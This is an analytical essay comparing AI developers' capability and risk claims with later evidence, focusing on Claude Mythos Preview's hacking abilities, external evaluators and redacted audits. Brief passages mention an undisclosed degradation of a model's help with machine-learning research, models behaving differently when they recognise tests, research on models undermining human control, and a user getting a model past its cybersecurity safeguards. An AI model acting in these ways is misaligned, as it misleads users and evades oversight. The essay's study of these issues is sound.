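*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) tested DALL-E 3, which OpenAI had released in late 2023, on the same kind of captions. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation tested. For "on", "near" and "in", people accepted more than 80% of its pictures, compared with less than 40% of DALL-E 2's. Conwell and Ullman had suggested that DALL-E 2 differed in kind from human understanding, and anyone who took that as a forecast would have underrated the next model.

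A public bet shows how hard it was to judge Google's Imagen while it was private. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that within three years an image model would correctly illustrate at least three of five difficult captions, with ten tries at each. That September he claimed victory based on pictures that somebody with access to Imagen had made for him, with robots in place of the people in the captions. Readers disputed the pictures, and professional raters at Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI outputs, decided that he had not won, so he agreed to wait. In 2025 he tried again with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which anyone could use, and won.

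The apparent lead of DALL-E 2 and Imagen was short. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, four months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 and three months after Google announced Imagen. The risks were real, but the worst abuses came through other products. Around the start of 2026, for example, users of the chatbot Grok made huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people.

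### Sora and the Gemini video

Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023 with a six-minute video in which Gemini seemed to watch a man's hands and chat with him about what he was doing. A caption on YouTube disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Google then told Bloomberg that it had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In the video, Gemini recognises a game of rock, paper, scissors from the man's gestures. In the real exchange, which Google described in a blog post, Gemini received three pictures of hands and a hint that it was a game.

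The Gemini video made no claim about danger, but it went further than selecting good outputs, because it showed a way of using Gemini that did not yet exist. Gemini's answers were real, and careful readers of the blog post could see how much help it had needed. But nobody could have corrected for the editing just by assuming that failed attempts had been discarded. A year later, Google let developers hold live conversations with Gemini over video. OpenAI had demonstrated something similar on stage in May 2024, so the ability was not especially hard for a rival to match.

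OpenAI was more careful with Sora, its video generator. When it showed the first clips in February 2024, it said they were unmodified Sora output. It also listed faults, such as a biscuit that has no bite mark after a person bites it. Sam Altman invited people on X to suggest prompts and posted some of the results the same day. This partly answered the objection to chosen prompts, though Altman still decided which requests to fill and which clips to post.

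The first outside film-makers to use Sora gave a better idea of how much selection good footage required. The Toronto group Shy Kids used it to make *Air Head*, a film of about 80 seconds about a man with a balloon for a head. Patrick Cederberg, who worked on the film, told the visual effects site fxguide that they had generated perhaps 300 times as much footage as they used, which would be between six and seven hours. They also had to edit out faces that Sora kept putting on the balloon and correct its colour, which changed between shots. People who watched the film on OpenAI's website could easily have credited the result to Sora alone.

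OpenAI released Sora to the public that December in a faster version called Sora Turbo. It made clips of up to 20 seconds, while OpenAI had advertised up to a minute in February. OpenAI warned that it often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions over long durations. By then Sora had lost much of its apparent lead. The Chinese company Kuaishou had opened its video generator, Kling, to users in June, and Tencent had published the weights of another a few days before Sora's release.

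OpenAI had delayed Sora partly over the risk of deceptive and hateful videos, and at first it limited users' ability to upload pictures of people. Sora 2, released in the autumn of 2025, provided stronger evidence about that risk. Within weeks, some users had made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., his estate had complained, and OpenAI had to stop users from generating videos of him.

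### OpenAI's o3 and the price of a high score

Test scores leave less room for selection than pictures do, but they depend on which version of a model takes the test and how much computing it may use. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and presented its results on two difficult tests. One was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. The other was FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and outsiders ran both tests again:

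| Test | Announced in December 2024 | Released model, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing | 41% at the low setting, 53% at medium |
| FrontierMath | Just over 25% | About 10% |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-1 test, checked OpenAI's December scores on puzzles it kept private. The o3 model scored 75.7% when it produced six attempts at each puzzle before settling on an answer, and 87.5% when it produced 1,024. The second run used about 172 times as much computing as the first.

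In April OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the one tested in December, adapted for chat and other products. The public model also used less compute than either of the December runs. The December model had been trained on some of the test's public puzzles, which is allowed but helps performance. Subscribers who expected o3 to score 87.5% were therefore expecting the performance of a version that OpenAI had never sold.

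Epoch AI suggested three reasons for the gap on FrontierMath, none of which implies that anyone invented a score. OpenAI may have used more computing power or better software around the model, and it had tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. OpenAI had said in December that the 25% score came from an "aggressive" computing setting, but many reports left that out.

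Google's launch of Gemini had raised the same problem a year earlier. Google advertised a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4. But Gemini Ultra was tested using 32 chains of reasoning for each question, while GPT-4 was tested in the usual way, with five examples provided. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% when tested the same way as GPT-4.

In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a reasoning model that it described as approaching o3's performance. OpenAI had invited safety researchers to test o3 before its release, and concluded in April that o3 fell below the company's "High" threshold for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks. In July OpenAI treated a successor, ChatGPT agent, as having reached that threshold in biology, as a precaution.

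### Which way the errors went

These cases are famous, not randomly chosen. Journalists return to a demonstration when the product disappoints, but have less reason to write about a release that matches its announcement. Outsiders also can't check claims about a model that is never released. We therefore can't use the number of overestimates in the table to estimate how often developers' claims mislead people.

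| Case | First claim or impression | Later finding | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: quality | Coherent pages of text after a few tries | Fluent, but poor at facts and simple sums | OpenAI about right; readers of the unicorn story alone probably too high |
| GPT-2: difficulty | Some researchers could copy it | Students published a close copy in about six months | OpenAI about right; headlines too high |
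| GPT-2: risk | Deceptive text at scale | Little sign of misuse; propagandists used later models | Probably too high for GPT-2, about right for its successors |
| DALL-E 2: quality | Draws whatever the caption describes | People accepted 22% of pictures of simple relations | Too high |
| DALL-E 2 and Imagen: difficulty | A few companies far ahead | Public weights for a rival within four months | Too high |
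| Image models: risk | Abusive and deceptive pictures | Large-scale abuse, mainly through other products | About right |
| Gemini video: quality | Live conversation about what it sees | Still pictures and typed hints | Too high |
| Sora: quality | Polished clips of up to a minute | Shorter clips; film-makers discarded nearly everything | Too high for typical output |
| Sora: difficulty | Far ahead of other video models | Rivals reached the public first | Too high |
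| Sora: risk | Deceptive and hateful videos | Abusive videos of real people with Sora 2 | About right for its successor |
| o3: quality | 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 25% on FrontierMath | 53% and 10% for the released version | Too high for the product, accurate for the version tested |
| o3: difficulty | A large lead in reasoning | An open model came close within months | Too high |
| o3: risk | Needed outside safety tests first | Below OpenAI's "High" threshold | No clear error |

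Public models soon caught up with most of the exaggerated impressions. The o3 model that went on sale in April 2025 fell short of what OpenAI had announced, but GPT-5, released that August, scored higher on FrontierMath than the announced o3 result. In December, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at under $12 a puzzle, while ARC Prize had estimated the cost of o3's best run at about $4,500 a puzzle.

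## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In most of those cases, the public eventually got to use the model or something close to it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but the public has never been able to use it for the security work that made it famous. In June, Anthropic publicly released a successor that passes questions about hacking to a weaker model. People therefore had to find other ways to judge whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities.

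### The April announcement

Anthropic picked three of the model's thousands of findings to describe to general readers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Another was a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that had gone unnoticed for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

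At the launch of Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. The June expansion, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, brought the total to about 200.

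Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never published one for a model it was not selling.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the technical details for Anthropic, including how much searching it took to find the OpenBSD flaw. The flaw was the most serious result of about a thousand runs on that system, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Their account is more informative than OpenAI's label on the unicorn story because it includes the total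 cost and some information about the other results.

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same tasks. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In another test, with about 7,000 starting points in open-source software, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs and Opus 4.6 of none. These comparisons are more informative than the three showcased flaws, though in April Anthropic was the only source for them.

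### What outsiders could inspect

More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and publishing their details would have helped attackers, so readers could inspect less than 1% of the findings. These were flaws that maintainers had fixed quickly and Anthropic had chosen to write about, so they were not a random sample.

Carlini and colleagues published hashes for some of the rest. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. Changing one letter of the document produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the text. Anthropic promised to publish the documents no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic already had that text in April, though a match does not show that the flaw is serious or even real.

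The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws rested partly on extrapolation. By April, security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic's 22 May update covered a much larger review of 1,752 reported open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. The reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical.

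The model had therefore overrated more than a third of the findings in the larger check. Anthropic may have selected the two sets of reports differently, but the April figure made the model's ratings look more accurate than they were. At the rate reviewers confirmed those ratings, about 3,900 of the 6,202 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical would still qualify as such.

Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. It covers all Claude models, so it doesn't show what Mythos alone contributed.

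| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Known to have been fixed | 629 |

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but they prioritized the most serious ones, so the rate for the 31,590 they did not review could be lower. Only about one possible flaw in 60 had a known fix, mainly because checking and repair are slow. A fix is stronger evidence that a flaw is real than a review is, because a maintainer has decided the problem was worth fixing.

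Outsiders could check some of this record. CSO, a security publication, reported early on that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck could link only one public flaw record to Glasswing. VulnCheck later went through Anthropic's published ledger and found several flaws that maintainers seemed to have fixed before Anthropic reported them. A rival company, AISLE, had found and fixed one of them, in the encryption software OpenSSL, well before Anthropic's report.

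### The argument over the warning

Some readers, including Simon Willison, largely accepted Anthropic's warning. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, urged governments to treat the model, and the trend behind it, as a national security risk. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Mythos Preview did not break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that AI had crossed a threshold at which its hacking abilities were "quite scary". Much of the later argument confused whether the model broke the trend with whether it was dangerous to release, although a model can follow a steady trend and still be the first one that is dangerous to release.

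The best-known sceptic was Gary Marcus, who had tested GPT-2 with arithmetic problems. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that Anthropic had tested the model on an easier task than real attackers face, with sandboxing, a protective layer, turned off. He also argued that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos could, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. He felt "we were played", but accepted that the demonstration proved regulators and software makers had work to do.

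His first objection seems to be about the Firefox test, and it is a good reason not to count the 181 successes as 181 ways into an ordinary user's computer. But Carlini and colleagues also described a browser attack in which Mythos Preview did get past the sandboxing. The other two objections depended on comparisons with other models, which few people could make properly in April.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, tried to judge Claude Mythos Preview from published scores. He noted that it was hard to tell how much better the model was while Anthropic kept it private. It had scored 83.1% on a well-known security test, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which he considered solid incremental progress. The same scores also mean that Mythos Preview failed about half as often. Both descriptions are accurate, but a single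 percentage can't show whether the tasks it still failed were the ones that mattered.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood reported that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the reaction as "drama" because smaller or cheaper models could get similar results. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explanatory video had drawn accusations of alarmism, was less sure, putting himself at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

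All these people follow AI closely, and it is harder to say what everyone else made of the warning. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans about AI in November and December 2025, too early to capture any reaction to Mythos. It plans to repeat the survey, which could show whether attitudes have changed, but a change would be hard to attribute to one model in a year with so much other AI news.

### What the small models reproduced

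The claim that small models could find the same flaws came mainly from AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing such flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code, and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it. All eight spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

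The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models worked out the whole problem, and another classified the code as secure. The models' ranking also changed from task to task, which is why Fort called AI's security skills "jagged".

These results show that a model can identify some of the flaws when given the relevant code. Mythos Preview started with the complete software and an instruction to find a security flaw, so it had to choose where to look, identify possible flaws, test them and rule out the false ones. Fort knew where each flaw was because Anthropic had already published the details. He acknowledged that the experiments did not show small models finding and exploiting flaws unaided, and argued that a well-designed system around the model could narrow the search.

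Such a system would need to discard false alarms. After a reader on X raised this problem, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. They reported a flaw in 12 of these 18 runs, and had reported one in all 18 runs on the faulty code, so a warning from most of these models was weak evidence that the code was unsafe.

This matters in a search because false alarms can far outnumber real flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A model that always catches the flaw but also flags two thirds of the sound functions would produce about 6,700 false alarms. The rate for ordinary code would probably be lower, because repaired code is unusually easy to mistake for faulty code. But even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms for one real flaw, and a person or another program would have to check them all.

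The small models were also at a disadvantage because each had to answer at once, without using tools or running the code. For a fair comparison, researchers would give them the complete software and the same tools and budget as Mythos Preview, then count the real flaws and false alarms each model reported. The $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD would buy about 180 billion tokens from the cheapest model Fort tested.

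AISLE has better evidence for its position than this experiment. Fort reports that since mid-2025 AISLE's system had found more than 180 flaws, confirmed by outsiders, in over 30 software projects, including 15 in OpenSSL. Nobody had pointed these flaws out beforehand. The system used various models, some of them Anthropic's, together with considerable human expertise, so its record shows that skilled teams could find important flaws before Mythos, but not that a small model could do so with a one-paragraph instruction.

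The Decoder covered AISLE's report and a similar one, and noted that both left open the possibility that Mythos was better at turning flaws into working attacks. AISLE had asked its small models only to reason about a working attack, not to build one.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this more directly. It had given AI models similar security tasks since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the hardest level of the institute's short exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

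Its longer test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which the Institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is a steadier measure because it counts the progress made in failed attempts.

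The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The Institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. These findings support part of Marcus's first objection, but they contradict the idea that Mythos was no real advance, at least for attacks with many steps.

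Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial site. The Institute later tested the stronger version that Glasswing partners were using, and it completed that simulation in three of ten attempts.

### Epoch AI's review

By June, outsiders had published enough for Epoch AI to compare all the public evidence it could find. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) separated finding a flaw from building an attack that uses a known one, two abilities that Anthropic had announced together.

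An index combining about 15 security tests measured how well models could build attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen little difference between the two models. Some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher. Newer and harder tests showed a clear gap between GPT-5.5 and the version that Anthropic gave its partners. The sceptics had often read the published scores correctly, but those scores were for a weaker model than the one announced. The same kind of confusion between versions had made the released o3 look worse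 than OpenAI's announcement, although in that case the public had the weaker version.

Many of the index's scores came from AI companies' own reports, and outsiders can't rerun some of the tests. The intervals for the two models also overlap slightly, so the seven-month figure is less certain than the ranking.

Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws, because no suitable test existed. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws made public by 21 major organisations and software projects, including Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. When Epoch AI updated the count, the June figure was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the announcement.

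The increase in flaws found was real, but Mythos Preview may not have caused all of it. Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million of free use, and many other organisations were also searching harder. With the same effort, they might have found many of the same flaws using older models. Anthropic's own account provides some evidence for this, since Opus 4.6 had earlier found 112 flaws in Firefox, all of which proved real.

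Mozilla's experience suggests a larger difference. It fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But nobody has published how much searching went into each total, and Epoch AI warned against treating companies given free access as neutral.

Results from the data-transfer software curl gave the opposite impression. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI inferred that older AI systems had already found nearly all of curl's flaws. That is possible, but curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and testing models on software with few flaws left cannot show much difference between a good model and an excellent one.

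Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building attacks and that its abilities were not "just hype". It could not determine how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget, but thought the main improvement in finding flaws was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. A model that can build attacks can check that a flaw is real by building one that works. Most of AISLE's small models lacked this way of checking.

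### The release of Fable 5

Two days before Epoch AI's review appeared, Anthropic released a successor model under two names, with different safeguards for each. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members. When someone asked Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, separate AI systems called classifiers detected the request and passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Bloomberg Law described the difference in the headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

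In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus took the release as proof that the April warning had been a sales technique. He wrote that the world had not ended, and that after two months a model supposedly too dangerous to release was on sale with some guardrails added. He pointed out that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had since moved to Anthropic, and he described their method as "Scare, hype, release."

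Anthropic's announcement does not mention Marcus, but it contains an answer to him. In April the company had said it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it could block their most dangerous outputs, so a release with safeguards was consistent with that plan. The comparison with GPT-2 is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI eventually published the complete model with nothing to prevent misuse, whereas Anthropic continued to withhold the abilities it had warned about. The absence of disaster is therefore little evidence of what would have happened if everyone had been able to use those abilities.

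The safeguards measurably reduced the capabilities the public received. On a test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2%, and Opus 4.8, which answers Fable 5 users' security questions, in 16.6%.

The timing gave Marcus better grounds for suspicion. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such models, and 18 days later it released Fable 5. Work on the safeguards may have been nearly finished by 22 May, but outsiders could not see what had changed. Anthropic reported that people invited to attack the safeguards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around them. It also disclosed that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

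A public release lets many more people test the safeguards. Soon after this one, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, and a US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that somebody had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a few software flaws. It objected that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. AISLE and Marcus had used much the same argument against Anthropic in April. Anthropic may well have been right in this case, but the government's letter gave no details, so the public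 heard only one side of the technical dispute. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls and that access would return from the next day.

Using Fable 5 could also mislead people about the underlying model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 originally gave worse help with some machine-learning research without telling users. Someone who tested it on that subject could have concluded that the model was weak, when Anthropic had deliberately limited it. After strong objections, Anthropic changed the system to tell users when it refused a request or passed the request to another model.

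### Difficulty and risk

The argument about small models drew attention away from better evidence of how hard Mythos would be to match. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to attack software, and that the ability had come from general improvements in programming, reasoning and independent work. If so, any competitor that made similar general progress could expect to get the same ability, even without seeking it. GPT-5.5 had already come close to the early version. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, an average leading model would also reach the same level before the end of 2026. Anthropic itself had repeatedly said that others would soon catch up.

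The risk is harder to judge. Anthropic warned about what would happen if attackers got the model before defenders had repaired their software, and it restricted access to prevent that. GPT-5.5 was publicly available and no catastrophe followed, which counts against the most alarming predictions about models slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which was much better at building attacks, and a short period without a visible disaster does not rule out attacks that victims have not noticed or reported.

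Anthropic kept the division when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Both again use the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Most people can now judge for themselves how well the model writes or programs, but they still depend on approved users and testers to learn how well it attacks software.

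## Outside testers and checkable results as substitutes for access

People who cannot use a model can learn about it from approved testers who publish what they find. A developer can also publish results that anyone can check without the model, such as a mathematical proof. Anthropic and OpenAI relied on both in the autumn of 2026.

### Who chooses the testers

When OpenAI shared GPT-2 with four partners in 2019, it chose the partners and could block their publications on safety grounds. Researchers at Stanford University later proposed that a neutral board oversee staged releases, because testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering outputs. Testers who want access to the next model have a motive to leave out the worst results from the current one, and readers would not know. If a board decided who got access, testers would risk much less by publishing results a developer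 disliked.

In 2026 developers still decided which outside testers got access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic wrote that evaluators need expertise and must be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

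A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In September, Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of groups but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

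The groups' announcements give some idea of the terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control of themselves or their successors. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is useful because a finding of "no problem" means little unless readers know what the tester was allowed to examine.

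*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such close ties would probably have to decline the audit.

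METR's record gives some reason to trust it anyway. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Three months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, so the unflattering review evidently did not end the relationship. This is only one case, though, and outsiders could not distinguish a tester who held something back from one who had found nothing.

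### What testers need to see

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Much of the risk also depends on how the company monitors the model, which a tester can't learn from the model alone, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research adds that the problem behind the hacking of Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, and that tests of the final version could not have caught it.

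A rule that outsiders must test a model before release does not apply if the company never plans to release it.

Irene Solaiman, whose scale of release levels runs from fully closed to fully open, is now head of policy at Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, she said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Tests of a private model are hard to repeat because the developer must agree to give a second tester access. Testers should at least state which version they used, since Epoch AI found that some low scores for Claude Mythos Preview came from an early version.

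### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a good test of how much outsiders can learn this way. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

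In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was an index that combines many test scores:

| How METR measured the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
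| Statistical uncertainty in that estimate (95% interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3, so "about twice" is a rough estimate. It also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. That reading no longer fit the data once METR added scores from internal models. This is good evidence that withholding models leaves the public behind, at least in judging how fast AI is improving.

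METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that exceeding two seemed "plausible", and METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two.

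The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy used a similar threshold as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is believable, since rivals would most like to know how a company trains its models and spends its computing power. Anthropic also let METR publish conclusions that were awkward for the company, so it does not seem to have used redaction mainly to protect its image.

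Even so, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts might interpret that evidence differently, but they can't see it. For example, METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

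METR secured the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's own findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers roughly how much is missing, as a count of discarded attempts does when published beside a sample, and they can lower their confidence in the conclusions accordingly.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued for going further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra thought that AI companies' safety claims were mostly too vague to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. Publishing the evidence would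 also expose bad investigators, whereas if testers deliver only a verdict, a company can invite friendly ones without anyone noticing. Cotra admitted that METR's own practice was imperfect, since its report on the Hugging Face hacking explained its methods but did not include its prompts.

New rules will make outside scrutiny more common. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an Illinois law will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. A legal duty answers part of Gyges's objection, because a company could no longer avoid all scrutiny by ending one tester's access. But how much the public learns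 will depend on what the auditors may publish, since a confidential audit could make a company safer without helping the public judge its models.

### Private tests on a public ranking

An outside test can mislead even when the company has no control over the questions. Visitors to Chatbot Arena wrote their own prompts, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. People who consulted the ranking could not know about the versions that had done worse.

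*The Leaderboard Illusion* proposed, among other remedies, a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on the number of private versions. A similar rule would suit withheld models. Before testing starts, the developer and the tester could agree that the tester will publish every score, with the version of the model that earned it. The developer could still keep its methods secret but could not drop a bad result after seeing it.

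### Proofs that anyone can check

Outsiders can check some results without testing the model that produced them. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. An internal model had produced the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, was ready the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's new manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

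A Lean proof contains an exact statement of the theorem and a chain of steps leading to it. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step is faulty. Anyone can download the files and run the check without using OpenAI's model or trusting the company.

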